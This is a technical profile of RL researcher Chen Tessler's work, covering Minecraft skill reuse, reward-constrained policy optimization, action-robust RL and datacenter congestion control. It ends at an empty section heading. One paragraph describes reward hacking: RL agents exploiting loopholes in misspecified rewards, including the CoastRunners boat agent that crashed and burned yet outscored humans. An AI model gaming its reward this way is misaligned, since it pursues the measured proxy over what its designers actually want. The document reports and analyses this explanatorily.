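# Chen Tessler: from reinforcement learning at the Technion to physics-based character animation at NVIDIA

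## Beginnings at the Technion and the reuse of skills in Minecraft, 2016–2017

Chen Tessler is a researcher in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. According to his NVIDIA staff page, *Chen Tessler*, he is a research scientist at the chipmaker's lab in Tel Aviv and earned his B.Sc. and Ph.D. at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. His NVIDIA author profile, also titled *Chen Tessler*, lists his current subject as physics-based character animation and control, in which a trained program moves a simulated body by controlling its joints.

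*A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft* (Tessler, Givony and colleagues, 2016), Tessler's earliest published work, describes a program that reuses old skills in new tasks. The preprint came out in April 2016, and AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, published the paper in 2017. Papers on learning under constraints and on robustness to disturbed actions followed in 2019. The Technion's list of graduates, *PhD and MSc Theses*, dates Tessler's doctorate to 2022, when a paper on controlling datacenter networks also appeared. From 2023 on, the papers are mainly about simulated humanoids. The online bibliography *Chen Tessler* lists at least 25 papers from 2017 to 2025.

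### Mannor's group

Shie Mannor, a professor of electrical engineering, supervised Tessler's doctorate. Mannor earned his own Ph.D. at the Technion in 2002, worked at MIT and McGill University, and has been on the Technion's faculty since 2008. He writes on the group page *Shie Mannor* that he wants to build machines that "learn, evolve, and improve over time", and asks applicants for "very strong mathematical skills and/or true hacking capabilities". The group's research ranges from RL theory to power grid management.

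Tessler's entry on that page, from about 2019, lists his interest as deep RL (RL with neural networks) and "bridging the gap between theory and what we observe in practice". Much of the classical theory covers programs that can store a separate number for every situation they may meet. A neural network has to estimate those numbers for situations it has never seen, and its errors can feed back into its own training. Tessler described his aim on *About me*, a personal page from his doctoral years, as finding the problems that arise only in deep RL and solving or reducing them so that programs perform better. Mannor remained a co-author after the doctorate and also has a research page at NVIDIA, *Shie Mannor*, which includes papers written with Tessler.

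The Minecraft paper has four equal first authors, Tessler, Shahar Givony, Tom Zahavy and Daniel Mankowitz, and Mannor is the fifth author. Mankowitz was then a doctoral student in the group, also studying how to plan with whole skills instead of single actions. He finished in February 2018, went to Google DeepMind, and wrote the 2019 paper on constraints with Tessler and Mannor. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the search for a better sorting routine into a single-player game and trained an RL program to play it. According to the bibliography *Daniel J. Mankowitz*, his other papers include work on commercial cooling systems and the magnets of fusion reactors.

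### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose someone has just moved to a city and walks to a new office every morning. In RL, the walker, or a program in the walker's place, is called the agent. The state is the corner where the agent stands, and the action is the street it takes next. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, such as −1 for every block and +20 for reaching the office door.

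Distant rewards count for less than near ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 ten steps away is worth about 7 now.

A policy is the rule that picks a street at each corner. In deep RL it is usually a neural network. The value function gives the total discounted reward that the walker can expect from a corner while following a given policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the same total for a walker who first takes street a at corner s and keeps to the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy these numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

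Q\*(s, a) = the expected value of [ r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next corner, and the maximum is over all the streets a′ that leave that corner. The value of a street is the reward for the next block plus the discounted value of the best street from the next corner. An agent that has Q\* doesn't need a map, because it can take the street with the highest value at every corner.

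The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, is a neural network that estimates Q\* from screen images. The training procedure stores past steps in a buffer and samples them at random. For each sampled step, it uses an older copy of the network to compute a target, the expression in square brackets above, and then adjusts the current network to move its estimate towards that target. Double DQN, a variant, picks the best next action with the current network but takes that action's value from the older copy, which reduces overestimation.

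Actor-critic methods, which matter for Tessler's later work, use two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. When the result is better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to choose the same action again in that situation.

### A controller over ready-made skills

A DQN that starts each task from scratch loses what it learned on the last one. Tessler and his co-authors aimed for lifelong learning, which they define as learning in which a system continues to learn tasks, retains its knowledge, selects what is relevant to a new task, and makes retention and selection work together. Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things in a world of blocks, suited this goal because its tasks break into parts. Building a wooden house involves chopping trees and cutting boards, and a player can use those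 skills again to build a small city.

They took their notion of a skill from the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. A skill has a set of states in which it may start, a policy that chooses the actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping, which can depend on the state or elapsed time. In the walking example, "go to the station" is a skill that covers many corners and needs only one decision.

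Tessler and colleagues first trained each skill as a separate DQN, called a Deep Skill Network, in a small room with a single task. They then placed a controller, the Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Network (H-DRLN), above the skills. The controller is also a DQN, with one output for each single action and one for each skill. If it selects a single action, the agent performs it for one step. If it selects a skill, that skill's network controls the agent until the skill ends, and then the controller chooses again.

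This calls for a change in the training target, since one decision may now last for many steps. For a skill that runs for k steps, collects the rewards r₁ to rₖ and stops in state s′, the target is

y = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ · max Q(s′, σ′)

where σ′ (sigma) ranges over everything the controller can choose in s′, single actions and skills alike. If the skill ends the task, the last term drops out. With k = 1 the formula shrinks to the ordinary DQN target. The buffer changes to match: it holds the state in which the skill began, the skill, the discounted sum of its rewards, and the state k steps later. By the group's account this was the first use of such a target in deep RL.

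With the longer target, a single update carries the value of a reward at the end of a room back to the start of the skill, whereas an ordinary DQN has to pass it back one step at a time. Skills also improve exploration, because an agent that tries them at random crosses rooms, while random single moves tend to keep it near where it began.

Keeping a full network for every skill becomes expensive as the skills pile up. The second version of the system therefore uses distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of "teacher" networks. Here the teachers are the finished skill networks. The student has one shared body and a separate output layer for each skill, so that a new skill adds a layer and not a whole network. For each state s the training procedure minimises

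‖ softmax(Q_teacher(s) / τ) − Q_student(s) ‖²

The softmax function turns the teacher's action-values into positive numbers that add up to one. A low temperature τ (tau) puts nearly all the weight on the teacher's highest-valued action, and a higher one spreads the weight more evenly. Distilling several policies into one network was already established, but the controller that learns when to switch between the distilled skills was new.

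### Rooms, doors and blocks

The agent's input in the experiments was the last four screen images, scaled down to 84 by 84 pixels. It had six single actions: move forward, turn left or right by 30 degrees, break a block, pick up an item and place it. The agent received a small penalty at every step until it reached the goal, which gave a non-negative reward.

Two of the five training tasks required the agent to find the exit of a room. One room had identical walls, which made it hard for the agent to tell where it was, and the other had obstacles that hid the exit. In the remaining three tasks, the agent had to walk to a spot and then pick something up, break a block or place one. Each step in the game took about 0.4 seconds, so the group set the DQN to do more learning between steps and tuned its settings until the skills worked. The table gives the success rates of four skills, first as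 separate networks and then after distillation into a single network.

| Task | Separate networks | Distilled, τ = 0.1 | Distilled, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with obstacles | 94.6% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Pick up | 100% | 99.6% | 83.3% |
| Break | 100% | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| Place | 100% | 78.5% | 73.0% |

Distillation thus saved memory at a real cost in reliability, and only picking up survived it almost intact.

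The first test of reuse took place in two connected rooms. The agent could move by itself or use the skill learned earlier in the room with identical walls. The exit of the first room looked different from the one the skill had been trained on, while the goal in the second room was the same. An ordinary DQN, held back by the look-alike walls, succeeded in 50% of attempts after 39 rounds of training. The controller with the skill reached 73% after a single round and 76% at the end. The group was surprised that the old skill alone, with no further training, succeeded 68% of the time in the two rooms. This is probably the most informative result in the experiment, because it shows that most of the advantage over the DQN came from the skill, with the controller's learning adding eight percentage points.

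The harder test had three rooms in a row. The agent had to get around obstacles to the first exit, collect a block and break a door in the second room, and place the block in the third, and it was rewarded only after finishing all of this. Over five runs each, the controller with separate skill networks succeeded in 85% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The figure was 91 ± 4% when the controller was trained with Double DQN, and 94 ± 4% when it also used the distilled network. Five runs are too few to show that distillation helped, but it did no harm here, even though the distilled skills were individually worse. If the agent ran each of the four distilled skills once and their failures were independent, it would succeed only about half the time. A controller that succeeds 94% of the time must be making up for failed skills, either by calling them again or by taking single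 actions.

The controller's choices during training fit this. Its use of skills rose from around the fiftieth round, and the reward rose with it. After round 93 it used skills less, and in the end they made up about a fifth of its choices. The skills came from rooms slightly different from the test rooms, so they were useful early on but a little clumsy later. Tessler and colleagues cite a theorem by Mann and Mannor that planning with both skills and single actions still leads to an optimal policy, because in the worst case the agent can ignore the skills. The theorem suggests but does not guarantee the same result for a deep network, which only approximates the values.

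Double DQN without skills never solved the three-room task, but the comparison somewhat favors the hierarchy. Its skills had already been trained with rewards for each part of the task, while the baseline received only penalties until it completed the whole sequence. The baseline did solve the task when the group added intrinsic rewards to the reward for finishing, but it needed far more training time, and the group left that result out of the comparison. The 39 rounds in the two-room test also exclude the time spent training the skill. Training skills therefore seems worthwhile when they will be reused, as in lifelong learning, though the experiments reuse them only once or twice.

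The group also did much of the work of dividing up the task by hand. They chose the sub-tasks, built a practice room and set a goal for each, and decided which skills to offer the controller in each test. They criticized an earlier method by Kulkarni and colleagues for relying on hand-made sub-goals, but their own practice rooms served much the same purpose. The skills were frozen while the controller learned, so it could work around a bad habit but not correct it. The group did not claim an end-to-end solution, but they did say the system had all the basic building blocks of a general lifelong learner. That description is generous, because the agent learned a handful of skills in one batch and never had to add to them over a long run of tasks. As next steps, the group proposed learning skills during the main task, refining old ones, and moving from purpose-built rooms to the real game.

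Agents for 3D games have since become much more general. Google DeepMind describes SIMA 2 as an agent that plays, reasons and learns with a person in virtual 3D worlds.

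## Learning the price of breaking a constraint, 2018–2019

The goals in the Minecraft rooms were simple enough to specify with a small penalty per step and a reward at the end. A walking robot's goal is harder to specify, because its designer wants speed but also wants the motors to last. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) introduced RCPO, an algorithm that lets the designer set a limit on wear and learns during training how heavily to penalize it. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019.

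### Loopholes and hand-set penalties

The three authors started from the problem that an RL agent "often learns to exploit loopholes and misspecifications" in its reward. A well-known example is a program OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It drove off the track, hit other boats and caught fire, yet scored 20% more than human players on average, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on RCPO. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* attributes such behavior to "imperfect but easily measured proxies" for what people want. A brief search found no talk, interview or post by Tessler on AI safety or alignment, so the paper's remarks are the closest thing to a public statement from him on the subject.

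The usual remedy is to add more terms to the reward. MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose walking and balancing tasks are commonly used to test RL methods. In its Humanoid task, the agent earns reward for forward speed and for staying up, and loses reward for using energy and for hitting the floor hard. Each term has a coefficient, and the best policy depends on the coefficients, so designers adjust them and retrain the agent until they like the result. A coefficient that works for one robot can make another perform very badly.

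A limit such as "average torque of at most 25%" is easier to choose than a coefficient because it means the same thing on every robot. But it covers only the harm that someone thought to measure. A limit on collisions would have restrained the boat only if a designer had foreseen the collisions and counted them. RCPO therefore addresses badly weighted rewards more directly than it addresses unexpected loopholes.

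### A penalty that adjusts itself

RCPO applies to constrained Markov decision processes, which are RL problems with a second signal, a cost c, alongside the reward r. Let J_R be the total discounted reward that a policy can expect, and J_C the expected value of the quantity under constraint, such as average torque or the chance of a crash. The problem is to

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ α

where α is the limit. A policy that stays within the limit is feasible. A standard technique, the Lagrange multiplier, folds the limit into the objective:

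min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of [ J_R − λ · (J_C − α) ]

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the penalty coefficient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". For any given price, the policy maximizes reward minus the charge for its costs. The training procedure then corrects the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − α))

Here η (eta) is a small step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but the price never goes below zero.

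Researchers had used multipliers in RL before. The difficulty that Tessler and colleagues took on was how to combine them with a critic when the constraint isn't a discounted sum. A critic learns from single steps by means of the Bellman equation, and average torque over an episode doesn't split up in the way that equation requires. Without a critic, the program has to play out whole episodes and learn from their totals, which vary a great deal. RCPO instead trains the actor and critic on a stand-in, the discounted sum of the costs. This amounts to replacing the reward at each step with the penalized reward

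r̂ = r − λc

and the critic's target for a step from state s to state s′ is

r − λc + γ · V̂(s′)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate of future penalized reward. The short template in the paper prints V̂(s) at this point, which is a slip; the proof in the appendix has the next state. The update of λ still uses the original constraint, measured over complete episodes. The stand-in thus guides the policy, and the real limit sets the price.

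The critic learns fastest, the policy learns more slowly, and λ changes slowest. The critic can then evaluate a nearly fixed policy, and the policy can adapt to a nearly constant λ. In the theory, the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's shrinks to zero as training goes on.

Two other methods of the time handled fewer kinds of constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, keeps each update close to the limit but handles only constraints on discounted sums. A method by Dalal and colleagues corrects individual actions and needs prior knowledge of the task.

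### Two gaits and one limit

Suppose a robot can walk in two ways. The fast gait earns a reward of 10 at an average torque of 0.4, the slow gait earns 6 at a torque of 0.2, and the limit is 0.25. After the penalty, the gaits are worth

fast: 10 − 0.4λ

slow: 6 − 0.2λ

The two gaits have equal penalized reward at λ = 20. When λ is lower, the fast gait scores higher, and its torque is 0.15 over the limit, so λ rises. When λ is higher, the slow gait scores higher, and its torque is 0.05 under the limit, so λ falls. λ therefore hovers around 20. An update during the fast gait moves λ three times as far as one during the slow gait, so training spends about a quarter of its time on the fast gait. This mixture meets the torque limit exactly, since 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25, and its average reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.

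A designer who fixes λ in advance gets either the fast gait, which breaks the limit, or the slow one, which has a reward of only 6. At λ = 20, every mixture of the two has the same penalized reward, so the robot has no reason to settle on a quarter. If all rewards doubled, the switch between gaits would move to λ = 40. RCPO would find the new value by itself, though it would take longer with the same step size. Tessler and his co-authors call this property "reward agnostic".

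In this example, the limit holds on average over many updates, but the designer keeps only the final policy, which could be the fast gait with a torque of 0.4. Real networks can learn gaits in between, which makes the jumps smaller.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theoretical result, Theorem 2, assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost, the stand-in for the real constraint, is feasible. This means that a policy must meet the real limit if no small change to it can lower its discounted cost. Under this assumption and with suitable step sizes, RCPO converges with probability one to a fixed point whose policy is feasible.

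Tessler and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a robot that applies no torque. This policy meets any torque limit and minimizes both the real cost and the stand-in, so the theorem applies if gradient descent can reach it from every starting point. A robot without torque doesn't walk, but the theorem allows this outcome because it guarantees only that the policy respects the limit, not that it is the best one available. Tessler and colleagues note that stronger assumptions, such as convexity, could guarantee optimality, but that practical constraints don't satisfy them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, later credited Tessler's paper with convergence to the optimal feasible policy, which is more than Theorem 2 proves. If the assumption fails, training may settle on a policy that breaks the limit, and the penalty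 discourages cost only as strongly as the designer's maximum for λ allows.

The theorem also doesn't cover behavior during training. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) made this objection in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, adding that three learning speeds are hard to tune. Early violations are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could wear out its motors before λ has risen far enough. At each step, their method estimates the cost already incurred in the episode plus the cost still to come, and allows only policy changes that keep the total within the limit. It respected the limits through most of training. They noted that "it is impossible to be 100% safe without some knowledge" of the environment, and their method did exceed the limits at the start of training in some tasks because the first policy was random.

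### A rover and six robots

The first experiment tested whether the discounted stand-in improved learning. A rover had to cross a grid from the top left corner to the top right, and the shorter routes passed more rocks. Each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction instead of the chosen one. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01, and hitting a rock ended the episode with a penalty of λ. The probability of failure had to stay below 1% in one version and below 50% in the other. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with direct optimization of the Lagrangian, which used whole episodes and no stand-in. RCPO learned faster and varied less in both versions.

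The second experiment used six simulated robots from MuJoCo and limited average torque to 25%. The underlying RL algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that restricts how far each update can move the policy. Each run lasted a million steps. For comparison, the group also trained agents with λ fixed at 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives the reward and average torque at the end of training.

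| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed penalty within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 at 30.4% | 11.7 at 2.4% | 72.7 at 24% |
| Walker2d | 3364.1 at 24.6% | 823.5 at 13.6% | 591.6 at 25.2% |
| Hopper | 2610.7 at 31.5% | 865.9 at 15.7% | 1138.5 at 26% |
| Humanoid | 617.1 at 28.6% | none | 606.1 at 24.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2989.5 at 37.8% | −0.4 at 13.9% | 1547.1 at 26.7% |
| Ant | 1313.1 at 36.7% | 1012.2 at 16.6% | 1031.5 at 15.2% |

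The results support the complaint about fixed penalties. A coefficient of 0.1 left Ant with most of its reward but reduced HalfCheetah's to nothing, and no fixed coefficient met the limit on Humanoid. RCPO came close to the limit on five robots without separate tuning for each. On Swimmer and Humanoid, it stayed within the limit and kept most of the unpenalized reward.

RCPO was less successful at staying within the limit. It ended slightly over on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the group counted these runs as "near feasible", although in the caption to their learning curves they accept only results at or below the threshold. RCPO failed most clearly on Walker2d, where the agent without any penalty was already within the limit and earned more than five times as much reward, so RCPO had not found the best feasible policy. The group excluded Walker2d from their claim of superior performance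 and called Hopper undecided. The choice of fixed penalty values also makes RCPO look better, because none lies between 0.00001 and 0.1. On HalfCheetah the torque drops from 40.8% to 13.9% across that gap, and a value in between might have done as well as the learned one.

The ICLR Blogposts tutorial repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with its own version of PPO and got comparable results, but it needed much larger penalties. With λ fixed at 1, ten times the value that had stopped the original robot, the tutorial's agent still earned about 1,500 at a torque of 39%. With λ fixed at 10 or 100, it applied no torque and stood still, the same harmless but useless policy that satisfies the theorem. When λ was learned, the tutorial gave it a higher learning rate than the policy so that it would grow fast enough, which reverses the order the theorem requires. RCPO removes the need to search for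 λ, but λ's own learning rate may still need tuning.

### Oscillation and the learning rate of λ

Tessler and colleagues made λ's learning rate decay slowly in the robot experiments "in order to avoid oscillations". Stooke and colleagues traced the oscillations to the standard update, which adds up all past violations, a method control engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, and starts to fall only after the cost has dropped below the limit. By then λ is too high, the policy becomes overcautious, and the cycle begins again. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

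Their remedy was PID control, which industry uses widely to regulate machines. With e = J_C − α for the current violation, the price becomes

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · [sum of past e] + K_D · [recent rise in cost])

The first term responds at once to a violation, the second is the old update, and the third raises λ when the cost is climbing, before it far exceeds the limit. This damped the swings and gave the best results up to then on Safety Gym, a set of test tasks from OpenAI. *CSPO* (2026) notes that it also adds more settings to tune. Researchers are still designing controllers for λ, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists another type from 2026.

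Mankowitz went on to work on λ's learning rate with Calian and other colleagues. Their 2020 paper, *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, considers limits that no policy can meet, as happens when a manager picks a target without knowing what is possible. Under such limits, RCPO keeps raising λ and the reward collapses. Their method, MetaL, adjusts λ's learning rate during training to reduce the critic's error. When violations persist whatever the policy does, the learning rate drops towards zero, λ settles, and the agent goes on to maximize reward with λ at that value.

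They compared MetaL with a version of RCPO on four simulated robots, under limits that ranged from easy to impossible. MetaL had an average reward of 921 and exceeded the limit by 0.24 on average. RCPO's figures were 648 and 0.17. The group scored each method by its reward minus 1,000 times the excess, which gave MetaL 678 and RCPO 479. An agent with λ fixed at 0.1 scored 641, also higher than RCPO. Because RCPO exceeded the limits by less, it would overtake MetaL if violations counted nearly four times as much. On the tasks with attainable limits, the two performed about equally.

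A policy can also stay within a limit in training but exceed it later, because the real machine differs from the simulated one. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a set of simulators that differed in details such as the length of a pole or a robot's thigh. They updated λ using the worst violation across the set instead of the violation in a single simulator. Across six tasks, their agents stayed within the limits better than agents trained with the non-robust methods they had adapted from RCPO.

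### Prices on length and harm in language models

Since 2025 several groups have used learned multipliers to train language models, often to shorten the long chains of reasoning that RL encourages. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, cite the RCPO paper as earlier work on constrained RL. Here the policy is the language model, the reward is for a correct answer, and the constraint is an average budget of B tokens (pieces of words) per response. For a response of length L the penalized reward is

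r − λ · max(0, (L − B) / B)

The penalty weight λ follows the same rule as in RCPO, but the reward penalizes only the excess. The group made this change because, in an earlier trial with a plain r − λc, the reward rose with every token the model left out, and its answers collapsed into very short, useless ones. The group also capped λ so that a short wrong answer could never score higher than a long correct one. On four mathematics tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 5,176 tokens per answer to 2,462, while its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%.

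*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same update as RCPO but doesn't cite it. Multipliers are much older than either paper, so the similarity doesn't show influence. *LEASH* also compares a learned multiplier with a constant one. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the learned multiplier gave 33.9% accuracy with 5,873 tokens, and the constant one gave 31.5% with 6,635. On a larger model with a tight length target, the results were almost identical. As in the RCPO experiments, a better constant might have closed the gap, since each comparison used only one.

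Other work penalizes harmful answers. In constrained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the model maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping its average harmfulness below a threshold. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to a small model and trains it with PPO on the reward minus the multiplier times the harm, which is the same form as RCPO's penalized reward.

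*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that guarantees for such methods hold only for an average over the policies that training passes through, and that nobody can average a large model's parameters this way. The gait example had the same problem, since the average met the limit but the final policy might not. The paper proposes a fixed penalty on the excess over the threshold instead. If the robot can mix its gaits, any weight above 20 on the excess torque would make the quarter-fast mixture the best choice, without oscillation. Someone still has to choose a large enough weight, and the limit still applies to average harm, so a single answer can exceed it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the learned multiplier but changes the updates, with the aim of making the last policy itself converge.

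## Disturbed actions, datacenter networks and the end of the doctorate, 2019–2022

RCPO assumes that a robot carries out the action its policy chooses. But someone may bump into a real robot, or it may carry a load that the simulator left out. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained agents against an adversary, a second policy that interferes with the agent's actions to lower its reward. They presented the work at ICML, another large machine learning conference.

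Yonathan Efroni, who shares first authorship with Tessler, was also a doctoral student at the Technion. The Technion dates his Ph.D. to 2021 and lists his thesis as "Lookahead Policies: Dynamic Programming, Online Planning and Reinforcement Learning".

### Two kinds of disturbance

In earlier theory, the designer specified an uncertainty set, such as the range of masses a car might have, and the goal was to find the policy that performed best in the worst case. Designers often don't know what to put in the set, and it was unclear how to extend the theory to neural networks. Tessler and his co-authors replaced the set with a single number α between 0 and 1.

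In their probabilistic model, the agent's action goes through with probability 1 − α, and with probability α the adversary's action replaces it. This resembles a sudden push. In their noisy model, the robot always performs a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b:

(1 − α) · a + α · b

This resembles a constant force, such as the pull of extra weight.

Suppose α = 0.1 in the probabilistic model, and a walker comes to a fork. The ledge path pays 10 if the next step goes as planned and −100 if the adversary takes that step. The inner path pays 7, or 5 after interference. On average the two paths are worth

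ledge: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

inner path: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8

An agent trained without an adversary takes the ledge because 10 is more than 7, while the robust agent takes the inner path. The ledge is the better choice only if α is below about 3%.

The best policy in the probabilistic model never needs to randomize. The value of a state s satisfies

V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)] + α · min over b of [r(s, b) + γV(s′)]

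where V(s′) stands for the average over possible next states. The agent's action appears only in the first term and the adversary's only in the second. The agent can therefore choose as if its action were certain to go through, and a single best action always exists. The danger of later interference enters through V(s′). At the fork, the agent picks the inner path whatever the adversary would do there, and the adversary would pick the ledge. Without discounting, the fork is worth 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 6.02.

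The noisy model doesn't separate in this way, because both actions go into the same blend. Tessler and colleagues use an example to prove that randomizing can help. It has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the blended action. If α = 0.1 and the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, so the blend is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead chooses between 1 and −1 by coin toss, the adversary has to choose its action b without knowing the result, and the average reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², which is at least 0.81.

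### Training against the adversary

For problems small enough to solve exactly, the group gives an algorithm that alternates between computing the agent's best policy against the current adversary and moving the adversary a fraction η of the way towards its most harmful one-step reply. In the probabilistic model, each round multiplies the distance from the optimal value by at most 1 − η + γη, which is 0.95 for γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. The proof doesn't apply to the noisy model, where finding the adversary's reply means solving a small game between the two players.

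The deep version extends DDPG, an actor-critic method whose actor gives one definite action for each state. A second network plays the adversary, and both learn from the same critic. In the probabilistic model, the critic's target is

r + γ · [(1 − α) · Q(s′, agent's action) + α · Q(s′, adversary's action)]

The actor moves towards actions that the critic rates higher, and the adversary towards actions that it rates lower.

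The group tuned both versions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot from MuJoCo. They tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of actor updates to adversary updates, and three ways of exploring. They did five training runs for each setting, then tested the final policies for 100 episodes without an adversary, on robots with masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could change its results radically.

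With α fixed at 0.1, the group tested other MuJoCo robots without further tuning, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. On most tasks, both the probabilistic and the noisy version beat ordinary DDPG, even with no disturbance. Tessler and colleagues suggest that robustness acts as a form of regularization, a restraint in training that helps a network generalize. Exploration may be another reason, since on Hopper the probabilistic version beat the baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally needs to try new actions. When the group collected training data with the agent alone and used the adversary only in the learning updates, the probabilistic version lost its advantage, while the noisy version kept most of it.

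On InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. The group suggested that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit a pendulum, and that an adversary with too much control makes balancing impossible. In theory, it shouldn't matter in the probabilistic model which player optimizes against the other, but performance fell when the adversary got more updates than the agent. The agent had fewer updates in that test, which may account for the drop.

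Tessler and colleagues call the deep version a heuristic because neural networks break the assumptions of the convergence proof. It also looks only for deterministic policies, which may not be optimal in the noisy model. They add that using a single α is simple but limiting, because the method can't prepare an agent for every kind of worst case.

Abdullah, Ren and colleagues at Huawei's British research arm (2019) tested the probabilistic version in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* and found it "lacking in robustness". They let the adversary change the simulator itself, for example the density of a robot's torso or the friction of the floor. They kept the altered simulator close to the original by limiting the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Their agents did better on pendulums with poles of different lengths and on two walking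 robots with different torso densities.

The comparison favored the Huawei method, because its adversary had trained on the same kinds of change used in the tests. The comparison also left out the noisy version, which Tessler's group had linked to changes in mass. But Abdullah and colleagues showed that ordinary DDPG was a weak baseline. It failed after small changes in pole length, while PPO, which also has no adversary, kept a full score over a wide range of lengths. Beating DDPG is therefore modest evidence of robustness.

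### Policies with more than one peak

Tessler's other 2019 paper with a fellow doctoral student, *Distributional Policy Optimization*, concerned the shape of the policy. Robot policies are usually Gaussian, meaning that they draw actions from a bell curve. Training shifts the curve towards better actions nearby, so it can settle on a low peak of the reward when a higher one lies beyond a dip. Tessler, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019) prove that for any starting Gaussian there is a problem in which the final policy loses nearly half of the best possible value. Their remedy, the Generative Actor Critic, uses a network that turns random numbers into actions and can represent any distribution, including one with several peaks. Training moves the policy towards actions that the critics rate above its current average, wherever they lie. Its best variants beat the strongest of three standard methods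 on four of six MuJoCo tasks, by 14% on Walker2d and nearly sevenfold on Humanoid, but fell 4% short on HalfCheetah and 8% short on Ant. The group tuned the settings for each task, which tends to improve results in such comparisons. They name heavy computation as the main drawback, since each update requires scoring dozens or hundreds of sampled actions.

### An internship in network traffic

During an internship at NVIDIA Research, Tessler worked on a problem in which thousands of agents act at once. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues trained a policy to decide how fast servers should send data. A flow is a continuous stream of data from one server to another. When several flows meet at a switch and together exceed its capacity, the excess waits in a buffer and delays grow. Once the buffer is full, the switch drops packets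 (small units of data). Operators want full use of the link, short delays, no losses and equal shares for all flows, but these aims conflict because a link that is always full tends to have a queue.

Each flow has its own copy of the agent, which receives only that flow's sending rate and round-trip time (the time a packet takes to reach its destination and come back), not the number of other flows. The agent's action multiplies the current rate by a number between 0.8 and 1.2, so the same policy can work at any speed.

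The reward has to lead these agents to equal shares even though none of them can observe fairness. The group chose

reward = −(target − inflation · √rate)²

where inflation is the round-trip time divided by its value in an empty network, and all flows have the same target. Flows that share a crowded switch see about the same inflation, because most of the delay comes from its queue. Only one rate then gives the best reward of zero, and it is the same for all of them.

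For example, suppose the target is 1, the inflation is 2 and rates are fractions of the link's capacity. A flow with 49% of the link has 2 × √0.49 = 1.4, which is above the target, so it should slow down. A flow with 9% has 0.6 and should speed up. A flow with 25% meets the target exactly, and four such flows fill the link. A higher target allows more traffic but causes longer delays.

Ordinary RL methods failed at this task, and the group gives three reasons. The other agents change during training, so old data soon goes out of date. A critic can't reliably estimate value from such a narrow view of the network. Policies that choose actions at random keep disrupting one another, so the flows never settle. The group therefore wanted a deterministic policy trained on fresh data without a critic, whereas RCPO and the action-robust agents had both used one.

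Their algorithm, Analytic Deterministic Policy Gradient (ADPG), uses the fact that the designers wrote the reward and know its formula. Instead of learning how reward depends on the action, it differentiates the formula. The policy's weights change in proportion to

[average of (target − inflation · √rate)] × [gradient of the action with respect to the weights]

The update raises the multiplier that the policy chooses when the flow is below its target and lowers it when the flow is above. The full derivative also includes a factor for how strongly the action affects inflation and rate. The approximation leaves out this factor, which is positive because sending faster raises both.

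### From eight flows to thousands

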